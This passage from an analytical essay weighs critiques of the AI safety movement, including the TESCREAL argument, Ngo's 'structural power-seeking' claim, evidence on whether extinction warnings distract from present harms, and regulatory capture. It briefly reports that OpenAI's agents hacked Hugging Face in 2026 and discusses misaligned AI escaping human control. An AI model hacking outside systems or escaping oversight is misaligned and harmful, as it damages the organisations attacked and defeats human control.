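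The board seat did bring formal power. When Musk left in early 2018, OpenAI listed Karnofsky as one of four remaining directors. In 2021 Karnofsky left the board and Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined it. She and three other directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he was back within days. Richard Ngo, a safety researcher who worked at OpenAI at the time, recalls that several senior safety staff pushed for Altman's return because they feared losing their influence.

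Anthropic depended more heavily on money from the movement. Investors with ties to effective altruism provided most of its funding for its first two years, before it had released a product. Tallinn led its first funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021. The second raised $580 million in 2022, including $500 million from FTX, the cryptocurrency business of Sam Bankman-Fried, a prominent effective altruist who was later convicted of fraud by a jury. Gebru said in 2023 that Bankman-Fried had supplied most of Anthropic's money. That was true in 2022, when his share was 71% (500/704), but by May 2023 Google and other investors had brought the total raised to about $1.45 billion, which reduced his share to roughly a third. Amazon and Google have since invested billions more.

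Gebru sees a cycle in this history. In her account, Musk and his allies panicked when Google bought DeepMind, so they started OpenAI. Then some of OpenAI's staff decided it wasn't careful enough and started Anthropic. She adds that in 2023 Musk signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development and announced his own company, xAI, the next day. Her timing is wrong, but Musk had already registered xAI about two weeks before the letter appeared. People who think a technology is dangerous and that someone will build it anyway have a reason to build it themselves, and each new lab gives the next group the same reason.

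### What safety researchers built

Ngo, who is now independent, argues that safety researchers played a major part in making AI more capable over the past decade. *What just happened?* (Ngo, 2026) describes how research meant to make AI safer ended up in OpenAI's most successful products. Christiano, Amodei and others developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. Christiano hoped to use such methods to supervise AI systems more capable than people. These methods also made language models much better at following instructions, which a company with no interest in safety would have wanted just as much.

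Amodei also led the scaling up of GPT-2 and GPT-3, partly on the grounds that safety research needed stronger models to study. Another OpenAI team taught a model, WebGPT, to search the web, and its leader argued that being able to look things up would make a model more honest. A researcher associated with that team described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web".

Christiano has argued that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it only on examples of good dialogue. Ngo replies that people preferred the answers of InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model trained on feedback, to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size. He assumes the larger model was trained on examples, but it wasn't, so the comparison doesn't show which training method works better. Other results in the InstructGPT paper do support his point, because people also preferred the feedback-trained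 model to one of the same size trained only on examples. No one knows how much this difference contributed to ChatGPT's popularity.

Some safety researchers justified faster progress by pointing to the risk of an "overhang". If computing power piled up for ten years while nobody knew how to use it well, a sudden breakthrough could exploit all of it at once, and AI would improve too quickly for anyone to adapt. Faster progress now would use up the spare computing power and make later progress slower. Ngo objects that researchers can always defend speeding up whatever they work on by assuming that something else will hold AI back. If AI systems soon do much of the research on their successors, early progress will also compound, which undermines the assumption that it makes later progress slower.

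Several replies to a companion post, *What just happened? A retrospective of AI alignment*, question whether anyone could have done better. One commenter suggests that making AI more capable was easier than making it safe, and that drawing attention to AGI was bound to make some people race towards it. Another thinks many of Ngo's readers will be glad that Anthropic exists, because it has done more good safety research than whichever company would have taken its place, though nobody can check a comparison with a hypothetical company. Ngo's complaint is that people who set out to advance safety faster than capability did the opposite, and that such people shouldn't be trusted with great power. He doesn't claim to know that the acceleration was bad for the world.

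The historical charge is therefore well supported for OpenAI and Anthropic, and at least partly for DeepMind. But the race might still have happened without the safety movement, since two of the advances that made today's models possible came from elsewhere. Geoffrey Hinton's group in Toronto transformed image recognition in 2012, and Google researchers published the transformer design in 2017. The movement's main contribution was to treat AGI as a realistic goal, and to finance it, several years before most investors did.

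### The TESCREAL argument

Gebru and Torres published *The TESCREAL bundle* in the journal First Monday in April 2024. Torres had been a longtermist before turning against the movement. TESCREAL stands for seven ideologies that the two see as overlapping so much that they form a single bundle:

| Ideology | Central idea |
|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to enhance their bodies and minds radically |
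| Extropianism | An optimistic version of transhumanism, and its first organised movement |
| Singularitarianism | AI that improves itself will soon far exceed human intelligence |
| Cosmism (the modern kind) | Humanity's successors should spread through space and re-engineer the universe |
| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better; the name refers to an internet community that Yudkowsky founded |
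| Effective altruism | People should use evidence to find the ways of doing the most good |
| Longtermism | Effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics |

The alleged link to eugenics is transhumanism. Gebru and Torres distinguish two waves of eugenics. In the first, Francis Galton and his followers tried to change the population over many generations by encouraging some people to have children and preventing others from doing so. The second relies on genetic engineering and other technologies that might change people within one generation. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, later became president of Britain's Eugenics Society. Transhumanists generally want individuals to choose their own enhancements, a position philosophers call liberal eugenics to distinguish it from state coercion. Torres doubts it would stay liberal in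 practice.

Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises the paper, and its argument comes down to five premises:

1. Transhumanism grew out of eugenics, and the other six ideologies share its history, ideas or members.
2. Followers of these ideologies expect AGI to bring either utopia or extinction, so they think the right people must build it.
3. These followers founded and funded the leading AI companies, and made AGI their goal.
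4. Nobody can properly test a system meant to do everything, because nobody can list what it is for.
5. The eugenicists' attitudes to race, disability and intelligence persist among these followers, and the cost of building AGI falls hardest on marginalised people.

Gebru and Torres conclude that the pursuit of AGI continues a eugenic project and is inherently unsafe. They want researchers to build systems with well-defined tasks instead.

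The premise about testing doesn't depend on the history. An engineer can check whether a program reads chest scans accurately, but can't check every use people might find for a chatbot. Developers do learn something by testing general models for particular dangers, such as help with making weapons, but they can't show that they have thought of every danger. AI safety critics make much the same point about systems more capable than people. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) also opposes AGI as the field's goal, and readers can agree with it without taking a view on eugenics.

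The premise about attitudes mixes a claim about what people in these circles believe with a claim about why AI systems discriminate. Torres has collected offensive statements from these circles, and says that several leading longtermists have approvingly cited Charles Murray, known for his claims about race and intelligence. *Whose Safety?* (2026) goes further, contending that the humanity these thinkers hope to save doesn't really include Black people. Such statements are good evidence about the people who made them, but much weaker evidence about why AI systems discriminate, because a model trained on biased text will pick up the bias whatever its makers believe. Gebru herself says that models learn dominant views from the internet.

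### How well the argument survives its objections

A belief's origin doesn't settle whether it is true. Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed the statistics of correlation, which researchers now use to detect discrimination in hiring software. His views on breeding don't make those statistics wrong. Likewise, the argument that a misaligned system might escape human control has no premise about posthumans or space colonies. To refute it, someone who rejects all seven TESCREAL ideologies would still have to say which premise is false. *Views on AI aren't binary*, a 2023 survey of these disputes, reports that some AI ethics researchers use the TESCREAL argument to deny the moral and intellectual legitimacy of alignment research, but a history of ideas can't show that the research lacks either.

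The TESCREAL bundle also groups together people who disagree about whether to build AGI, which is the choice it is supposed to explain. Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, contrasts Yudkowsky, who wants AI research paused indefinitely, with the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks that delaying AI causes deaths. Torres answers that the two camps share a vision of the future and differ mainly on how likely AGI is to kill everyone. Brennan partly agrees, comparing the camps to Republicans and Democrats, who both take liberal democracy for granted but disagree about nearly everything else. But that difference over probability decides whether someone tries to build AGI or ban it, so you can't predict which they will do from knowing that they are a "TESCREAList".

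Brennan, writing in a magazine with ties to effective altruism, says that many effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman. According to the *TESCREAL* entry on Kris Yotam's wiki, Habryka, a prominent rationalist, joked that he had apparently been in league with cosmists without ever meeting one.

Torres makes a stronger case against longtermism itself. Torres cites an estimate that 10⁵⁸ people could live in the future. If so, cutting the risk of extinction by one part in 10⁴⁰ would save 10¹⁸ lives in expectation, far more than the number of people alive today. A longtermist who took this calculation literally could justify almost any harm to present people. Brennan replies that longtermists mostly regard such results as paradoxes to solve, and that people who work on AI risk expect dangerous AI soon. Brennan concludes that the real disagreement is about facts,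 because anyone who thinks AI might kill everyone within thirty years will worry about it whether or not they accept longtermism.

Gebru acknowledges that many prominent people who fear superintelligence never belonged to the bundle. She says that Yoshua Bengio "was not in that bundle" and that he changed his mind after talking to Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk. She says Hinton wasn't in it either, and points to the influence of his former student Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. Even if she is right about who influenced them, that doesn't show their fears are mistaken, because people often learn of real dangers from friends.

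Gebru and Torres's best answer to these objections is that they are explaining who chose the goal, and the objections largely don't affect that explanation. They accept that many people working on AGI don't hold these views. In a later encyclopedia chapter, *TESCREAL*, Torres says the framework addresses the root causes of the race, not its effects on society. If a mining company's founders believed that gold had healing powers, that belief might explain why they opened the mine, even if all the miners were there for the wages, but it wouldn't help us judge whether the mine was going to collapse.

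Read this way, the argument explains the early years better than the present. In the early 2010s AGI had no customers, so its funders had to believe in it. Legg's fears and Altman's remark about Yudkowsky fit that account. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres accepts that Microsoft and Google want profits but calls the ideologies an equally integral part of the picture. That claim is harder to defend in 2026. Chinese companies have joined the race and AI products sell on an enormous scale, so the race would probably continue even if every longtermist left it.

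These beliefs may still influence the risks powerful people will take. In *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, Torres (2025) recounts an interview in which Thiel hesitated when asked whether he would prefer the human race to survive. It is reasonable to ask what the people financing this technology want it to do, although one investor's hesitation doesn't reveal a company's plans.

### Ngo on structural power-seeking

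The AI safety community can attract distrust even if its members hold no utopian beliefs. In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, written while he was still at OpenAI, Ngo (2024) called the community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to act in ways that significantly increase its power, whatever its motives. His examples include raising a lot of money, seeking influence in governments and companies, and trying to control which values AI systems learn. The community also favours people who share its worries for jobs and grants, recruits students, and tries to keep some research and models from being released.

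Ngo accepts that every group that wants to change something seeks power to some degree. He thinks AI safety does so more than most advocacy groups because its members judge actions by their results, feel that time is short and focus on recruiting elites. Outsiders can't easily tell someone gathering power to prevent a catastrophe from someone gathering it for themselves, so they resist both. He cites criticism of billionaire philanthropy and the movement for open-source AI as examples of that resistance, and expects the struggles to get fiercer as more people realise what control of AI could be worth.

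Ngo suggests that the community should do more to earn legitimacy, by informing the public and designing safeguards against anyone gaining too much control. It should also care less about whether decision-makers already fear AI and more about whether they are competent, since competent people will notice the danger as the evidence grows. Above all, he advises people to stop thinking it is their job to *ensure* a good outcome, because anyone who thinks that way will see other people's freedom to disagree as a flaw in the plan.

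Some readers objected that Ngo had compared AI safety with other movements without measuring anything, and asked whether it sought more power than the Sierra Club or the Fabian Society. He replied that he had said "most" groups, not all, and admitted he wasn't sure. His claim remains an impression, but one could test it by comparing the share of its budget each movement spends on placing people in government.

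Habryka denied that AI safety was a single power base, pointing out that the largest funder had cut off his own organisation. Ngo compared this to an Episcopalian insisting that he had nothing to do with the Baptists, since the differences that matter to members matter very little to their neighbours. Another critic argued that asking the American government to restrict AI gives power to the government, not to the person asking. That is fair if officials make the decisions themselves, but less so if they rely on the movement's own experts to judge which models are safe.

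The most awkward objection was that Ngo worked for OpenAI, which was seeking more power than any safety group, and that much of what he called power-seeking was an attempt to restrain companies like it. After readers complained, Ngo added a note disclosing his job. He said he had left out AI companies because everyone already knew they sought power.

Since leaving OpenAI, Ngo has become much more critical of the AI companies. When Christiano joined OpenAI's board in 2026, weeks after its agents had hacked Hugging Face, Ngo resigned from Constellation, a shared workplace for AI safety organisations. He wrote that fear of offending executives had driven much of his behaviour at OpenAI, and that he couldn't find a single critical comment about the company from Christiano's earlier years there. This fits his 2024 argument, because people who value their access to power are reluctant to offend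 the people who grant it. Christiano could use his seat to restrain OpenAI, much as Open Philanthropy hoped to do in 2017. Ngo expects him mainly to help the company deflect criticism, unless he commits to speaking openly and shows that he is willing to be fired for it.

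## The argument that extinction warnings distract from present harms

The open letter that Musk signed in March 2023 set off the best-known quarrel between AI safety critics and AI ethics critics. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Tegmark co-founded. It called on all AI labs to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, and on governments to step in if the labs wouldn't. More than 31,000 people eventually signed. They asked whether humanity should "risk loss of control of our civilization", but also whether it should let machines spread propaganda and automate away all the jobs.

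The letter's list of supporting research opens with "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", but Margaret Mitchell and her co-authors on that paper objected. Mitchell thought the letter took many questionable ideas for granted, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she said. Reuters also reported that Musk's foundation was a major donor to the institute.

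Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks that help people recognise synthetic media, but thought that fear of imaginary digital minds overshadowed them. They complained that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way, such as worker exploitation, data theft, the flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and answer for what their products do. They also objected that talk of powerful digital minds encourages people to blame the machine when the company that built it is responsible.

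Their complaint that the letter ignored present harms was too sweeping. The signatories asked for liability when AI causes harm and for regulators dedicated to AI, and they didn't want "unelected tech leaders" to make the big decisions. But they proposed nothing specific for the workers who filter disturbing output for chatbots, or for the artists whose work the companies had copied. Their main demand, a pause, wouldn't have helped these people either. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), it didn't cover systems already on the market, and those were the systems that worried Gebru and her co-authors.

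### Gebru's statements in 2026

By 2026 Gebru was putting more weight on the companies' motives. On 29 September President Trump and executives from companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI signed voluntary AI safety standards at the White House. Two days later Gebru told Goodman that industry leaders were marketing their systems as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" instead of discussing how unreliable they are. She added that they were lobbying to police themselves and so avoid liability under existing laws.

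In an interview with Duran (2026), *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, Gebru said the companies' warnings carry a coded message that the technology will bring utopia if the good guys control it and the apocalypse if anyone else does. She thought OpenAI and Anthropic had been intensifying this rhetoric because they wanted defence contracts and were about to sell shares to the public.

Gebru's reading fits some of the people she means. Musk helped start OpenAI because he didn't trust Google with AI, which is close to the message she describes. But her reading doesn't fit Yudkowsky, who wants nobody to build superintelligence. Her own recollections also count against the idea that the companies invented the fear to sell shares. She told Duran that in 2015, before OpenAI had a product to advertise, she asked Musk whether climate change wasn't the real existential risk. He answered that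 climate change would not kill every single human but AI could.

Gebru also said that the companies were now using the danger as an excuse not to sell shares. Anthropic sold shares less than two weeks after the interview appeared. If companies can use extinction warnings both to promote a share sale and to excuse not holding one, then we can't judge whether the warnings are marketing by whether a company sells shares.

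### Swoboda and colleagues' version of the argument

Most people who make the distraction argument do so in interviews and opinion pieces, so its steps are often left for the reader to work out. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed it as follows:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects:
   - it increases hype and investment;
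   - technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while advocating self-regulation;
   - AI companies frame public discussion around future risks;
   - political leaders aim legislation at AI that doesn't exist yet.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from dealing with the harms AI causes today.
3. Therefore it distracts from dealing with those harms.

For each effect, they asked whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would crowd out action on present harms. They concluded that the argument is largely unsupported. One of the seven authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter and so has a stake in the answer.

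The claim about investment comes mainly from a 2023 Nature editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. It argues that if AI looks all-powerful, countries will compete to have it, which brings in investors and weakens the case for regulation. Funding for generative AI did rise nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023. Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT is the simpler explanation, because it impressed investors and alarmed people at the same time. That is convincing for 2023 but not for the decade before, when people who feared superintelligence put early money into DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Even so, more money for AI companies means more data centres and more badly paid labelling work, which might increase present harms, but it's hard to see how it would distract people from them.

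AI executives have a lot of influence over policy. Besides the White House agreement, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI platform Hugging Face briefed the UN Security Council on AI's risks in September 2026. But Swoboda and colleagues note that tobacco and energy executives also dominated the debates about their industries, usually by playing down the risks. Executives have access to policymakers because of their power and money, whatever they say about extinction. When Trump announced the voluntary standards, he talked about how brilliant the executives were and how far ahead America was. Extinction warnings more plausibly affect what executives discuss with policymakers than whether they get access.

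Swoboda and colleagues cite Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as evidence that companies don't steer discussion towards the future. In 2024 he called biased and historically inaccurate pictures from the company's Gemini model "unacceptable", and Google took the feature offline. This is weak evidence, because a company will usually fix a fault that embarrasses it in front of customers but may still prefer not to discuss how much its data labellers earn. They make a better point about OpenAI, whose secrecy agreements could stop former staff from warning of catastrophe as well as from making other complaints. A company that wanted the public to dwell on extinction would have had little reason to prevent those warnings.

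The evidence on legislation quickly became outdated. Swoboda and colleagues cite President Biden's 2023 executive order, which covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. They also note that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes in 2024 but vetoed one on catastrophic risks. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and Newsom signed California's law on frontier AI that September. Neither change looks much like distraction, because Trump dropped the rules on present harms and future dangers together, and Newsom signed protections for users of companion chatbots within weeks of signing the frontier AI law.

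The reconstruction also makes the critics' case harder to prove than it needs to be. Swoboda and colleagues' version requires all four effects to exist, whereas someone like Gebru needs only one of them to be real and damaging. Swoboda and colleagues also ask whether talk of existential risk *causes* executives' influence, when many critics would say that executives already had it and use the talk to keep it. They do accept that there may be some distraction. For example, someone worried about bias might want companies to clean their training data first, while someone worried about superintelligence might think that does little good.

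People who call extinction warnings a distraction can mean at least three things: that the warnings draw public attention away from present harms, that they take up funders' money and lawmakers' time, or that companies use them to distract people on purpose. Each claim needs different evidence, because one can be true without the others. Voters could worry equally about bias and extinction while a parliamentary committee spends its only hearing on extinction, and a company could try to distract people and fail.

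### Does the public stop worrying about present harms?

Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* warned in 2023 that focusing on a rogue superintelligence could distract the public, regulators and researchers from surveillance, disinformation and the military misuse of AI. One can test this claim, at least for the public, by showing people alarming news and asking what they worry about afterwards.

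Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this argument in three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. Study 1 had 3,000 American participants, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans. Participants were assigned to read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing style wouldn't affect the results.

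Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were in the next ten years, and how much impact they would have. The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and 0.25 in Study 3. The table shows how the same headlines changed ratings of *immediate* harms compared with the control group, where a negative number would indicate distraction.

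| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change | P-value after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing immediate harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harms | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
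| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The P-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests, a few would pass the usual 5% threshold by luck.

Six of the seven changes are positive, and the exception, a drop in perceived impact in Study 2, only just misses the threshold. If Study 2 were the only study, AI ethics critics could fairly cite the drop as a sign of distraction. But it didn't reappear in Study 3, which was larger and had each person rate every immediate harm, rather than just one as in Study 2. A rough calculation from Study 3's published figures suggests that the true effect there was between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4. Study 2 was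 also the only one with British participants, so a real difference between the countries is possible.

The experiments' rating scales are a more serious limit than sample size, because participants could give every danger a ten without choosing between them. Hoes and Gilardi also had people rank risks, which does require a choice, but they based their verdict on the ratings. The impact scale looks crude too, since participants rated the impact of catastrophic outcomes about the same as that of immediate harms, which is odd if they took the question literally. And because the researchers picked the headlines each group saw, the experiments didn't test the effect of editors' choices. An editor with space for one AI story has to decide between a resignation at Anthropic and a discriminatory hiring tool, and that decision affects which risks readers worry about.

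Hoes described the result cautiously in a University of Zurich statement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems. The forum post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* overstates the result by citing the study as showing that the claim of distraction "simply is not true", although the study tested only what people say right after reading the news.

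Weaker evidence supports the same conclusion. A survey of 82 people, posted on a forum for effective altruists, found that those who worried more about AI safety also tended to worry more about bias, though the correlation was modest (0.28). Asking people about safety first didn't lower their concern about bias, and slightly raised their support for policies against it. The survey was done for a course on AI safety, and with so few people it could easily have missed a moderate effect. Swoboda and colleagues also cite Google searches about AI ethics, which held steady or grew after the warnings of 2023. But interest in AI generally was growing then, so searches about ethics might have grown faster without the warnings.

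Extinction may also be less gripping than critics assume. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about existential risk have not produced lasting public mobilisation, and that concern rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. Coxon's resignation post drew a huge audience ten months later, which shows that the subject can at least attract attention. However, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Americans were growing unhappy with AI over jobs, power bills and data centres long before extinction became a mainstream topic. Finding out whether those worries then faded would require surveys from before and after September 2026.

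### Money, careers and lawmakers' time

The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's result is evidence against distraction in individuals, but says it leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. These are scarcer than concern, because a dollar or an hour of a committee's time can be spent on only one issue.

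The ten foundations behind Humanity AI plan to spend only about a quarter as much a year as Coefficient Giving gave to AI safety in 2025. *Views on AI aren't binary* reports that AI ethics researchers complain that work on existential risk takes money and talent away from work on present harms. It also notes that some people dispute whether this imbalance exists.

But a gap doesn't show that one field took money from the other. If Moskovitz and Tuna stopped worrying about superintelligence, their money would be more likely to go to the health charities they also support than to Gebru's institute. Funders who support AI ethics kept giving after the warnings of 2023. The Ford Foundation gave Gebru's institute $1 million for three years in 2021 and $1.1 million for two years in August 2023, which raised the yearly amount from about $330,000 to $550,000. Its yearly support for the Algorithmic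 Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose from about $114,000 to $443,000. A couple of grants can't settle the matter, but if money had suddenly been diverted, we would expect them to have shrunk.

Crowding out is more likely in careers. A computer science student who writes a dissertation on controlling superintelligence can't also write one on biased hiring software, and *Views on AI aren't binary* notes that AI ethics researchers see the safety community as better at recruiting students. Measuring the loss would require asking applicants to safety fellowships what they would otherwise have worked on, and tracking what those who narrowly missed a place did instead. If most of them went into finance or ordinary software jobs, AI ethics lost few researchers to AI safety.

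Companies also have a limited number of research posts. Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team in March 2023. News of the layoffs came out more than a week before that month's pause letter, when Microsoft was hurrying to put OpenAI's models into its products. That commercial pressure is enough to explain the decision, without attributing it to concern about superintelligence.

Critics have some real examples of extinction warnings drawing lawmakers' time away from present harms. At the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023, three of the four discussions of risk covered subjects related to catastrophe, and the fourth covered society, including democracy and fairness. Swoboda and colleagues reply that international meetings naturally deal with global dangers, just as climate summits spend more time on warming than on air pollution. That reply is reasonable for one summit,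 but less so for a permanent institution. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias. The institute thus stopped working on a present harm to concentrate on severe risks, although the government justified this mainly by citing weapons, cyber attacks and crime, not superintelligence.

Early on, the House of Lords called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, though it would not rule out catastrophe. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* recounts the Lords' position but objects that even this debate leaves out much of the world. People in Kenya, for instance, were living through misinformation wars before large language models existed.

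US senator Bernie Sanders has become a test case for this argument. In May, Bender and Hanna (2026) mocked him in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)* for hosting a panel on AI's existential threat with Tegmark. By September he had proposed a ban on superintelligence and was arranging a briefing for other senators, Axios reported. But he had also called for a national moratorium on new data centres in December 2025, so his interest in superintelligence hasn't replaced his interest in what the industry does now. His staff's time is limited, though, and nobody outside his office knows what other work they have set aside.

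Attention to one danger can also help lawmakers act on another. In April 2023, members of the European Parliament who were negotiating the EU's AI Act responded to the pause letter with their own letter. They found parts of the pause letter alarmist but shared its sense of urgency. The law they later passed bans some forms of social scoring, regulates AI in hiring, and sets duties for developers of the most powerful general models. We can't know whether it would have been stronger on discrimination without the warnings about extinction.

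A proper test would count the bills, hearings and enforcement actions on present harms in several legislatures before and after a burst of extinction warnings, and check whether the counts fell more where the warnings got more coverage. Coxon's resignation is an obvious starting date. Until someone runs this test, the claim about lawmakers' time is plausible for particular institutions but unproven in general.

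### Do companies use the warnings on purpose?

Some critics go further and accuse companies of talking about extinction to change the subject. In May 2026 Emily Bender told the BBC that companies are saying "look over here" while they damage the environment and exploit workers, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, makes a similar case about data centres and AI weapons, and adds that technology executives are getting extremely rich in the meantime.

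This accusation is about intentions, so it can't be refuted by Hoes and Gilardi's experiments or confirmed by a gap in funding. The timing looks suspicious because Anthropic was weeks away from offering its shares when Hubinger posted that AI could kill everyone. Axios reports that many people took the post for either a terrible blunder or calculated fear marketing. But Hubinger also wrote that the company had no plan for controlling superintelligence, which would be a strange way to attract investors. Swoboda and colleagues argue more generally that frightening people is a risky way to avoid regulation because frightened voters tend to want more of it, and Sanders's proposed ban supports their point.

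Lawsuits forced tobacco companies to release internal documents showing that they had known about the dangers they publicly denied. The nearest equivalent in AI is the correspondence released through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In May 2015, Altman wrote privately to Musk that he thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so someone other than Google should do it first. The email suggests that the fear was sincere, but it also closely resembles the coded message Gebru describes, that the danger is a reason to trust the right people with the technology.

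An executive who really fears superintelligence may still bring it up more often because it is a more flattering topic than a lawsuit over stolen books. Coxon's claim that executives admit to more fear in private than to the press is evidence against the fear being invented, but it doesn't rule out that they emphasize it because it is convenient. The charge that companies benefit from the subject is therefore much easier to believe than the charge of deliberate deception, which has little direct support.

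Gebru and her co-authors' point about blame may matter more here than the question of attention. If a chatbot gives a teenager dangerous advice, people who are used to thinking of AI as a mind with its own aims might blame the chatbot and forget the managers who decided to release it. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* says that describing AI in human terms can obscure such decisions, but that its specific role in distraction needs more research. Researchers could adapt Hoes and Gilardi's design to test this by showing people the same headlines and then asking who should pay compensation.

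### Whether a warning is a distraction depends on whether it is true

People call something a distraction when they think it matters less than what it takes attention from. A doctor who leaves a patient with a broken wrist to treat another with a heart attack hasn't been distracted. If Hubinger is right that AI has more than a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone within a decade, lawmakers should take some time away from other problems, even serious ones, but almost any time they spend on extinction is wasted if the chance is practically zero.

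In response to Nature's editorial, *Big bang, low bar* argues that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Calling extinction speculative is therefore not enough to dismiss it. Critics would need to argue that the probability is tiny, or that nothing useful can be done about it yet. But the principle doesn't determine how much to spend, and applied without limit it would justify spending the whole budget on any sufficiently terrible scenario. Bender and Gebru think the story about digital minds has no more basis than a fantasy, so in their view the risk doesn't meet even this lower threshold.

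Alex Turner has acted on both kinds of concern. He says he left Google DeepMind over autonomous weapons, which also concern AI ethics critics, and in 2026 he still ranked extinction as the greater risk. The journalist Kelsey Piper has written since 2018 that advanced AI might threaten humanity, and she also broke the story of OpenAI's secrecy agreements. Their examples count against the idea that fear of extinction makes people indifferent to what companies do now, but they don't show how a government or a foundation will divide a fixed budget.

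Present and future harms may also be connected. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022), which the pause letter cites, argues that the social and political damage from existing systems can make other existential risks worse. A country whose people have lost trust in shared facts, for example, might handle the next pandemic badly. If so, someone who cares only about extinction still has a reason to fight disinformation. But Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen present their paper as a first step and don't estimate how large the effect is, so a funder can't use it to decide how much to spend on fighting disinformation.

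### Dismissing extinction can suit companies too

Some of the people who call extinction a distraction run or represent AI companies. Fortune (2023) reported in June that Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, had dismissed debates about human extinction as a distraction. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that current problems with AI deserved full attention and was sceptical of what he called futuristic predictions. Both companies had something to lose from rules on powerful models. Meta was also letting anyone download its models, which is hard to defend if the next one might be dangerous.

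Anyone who rejects Hubinger's warning because Anthropic sells AI should therefore be equally suspicious of Clegg's reassurance. Gebru's criticism is different because she lost her job at Google and has no models to sell. But a company can still use her argument for its own purposes, by agreeing that present harms come first and then opposing rules on those harms as well.

In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill, sparing developers of the largest AI models a legal requirement to take precautions against catastrophe. He said the bill could burden the state's AI companies and that it overlooked smaller, specialised models that might prove just as dangerous. OpenAI had opposed the bill, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had signed a 2023 public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

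## Regulatory capture and the companies' calls for rules

Some critics think AI companies mainly want to avoid rules, while others think they want rules they can write themselves. Either aim could lead to regulatory capture, which *Brainrot* (2026) defines as regulation moving from the public interest towards the interests of particular groups.

This definition concerns the result, so a company's sincerity doesn't settle whether a rule is captured. An executive who honestly fears AI can still persuade a government to adopt a rule that mostly hurts competitors, and a cynical one can support a good law. Calling a rule captured also requires comparing it with the rule the public would have got with less industry influence.

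The US Civil Aeronautics Board is a textbook case of regulatory capture. Airlines needed its permission to fly between states, and in 40 years it never approved a new major long-distance airline, according to The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026). Any single refusal might have been reasonable, but together they protected the existing airlines from competition.

### How companies influence regulators

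The most familiar method is to lobby against a rule or for a weaker one. Altman publicly called for AI regulation throughout the spring of 2023. That June, Time reported that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to weaken its AI Act and had told officials that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system.

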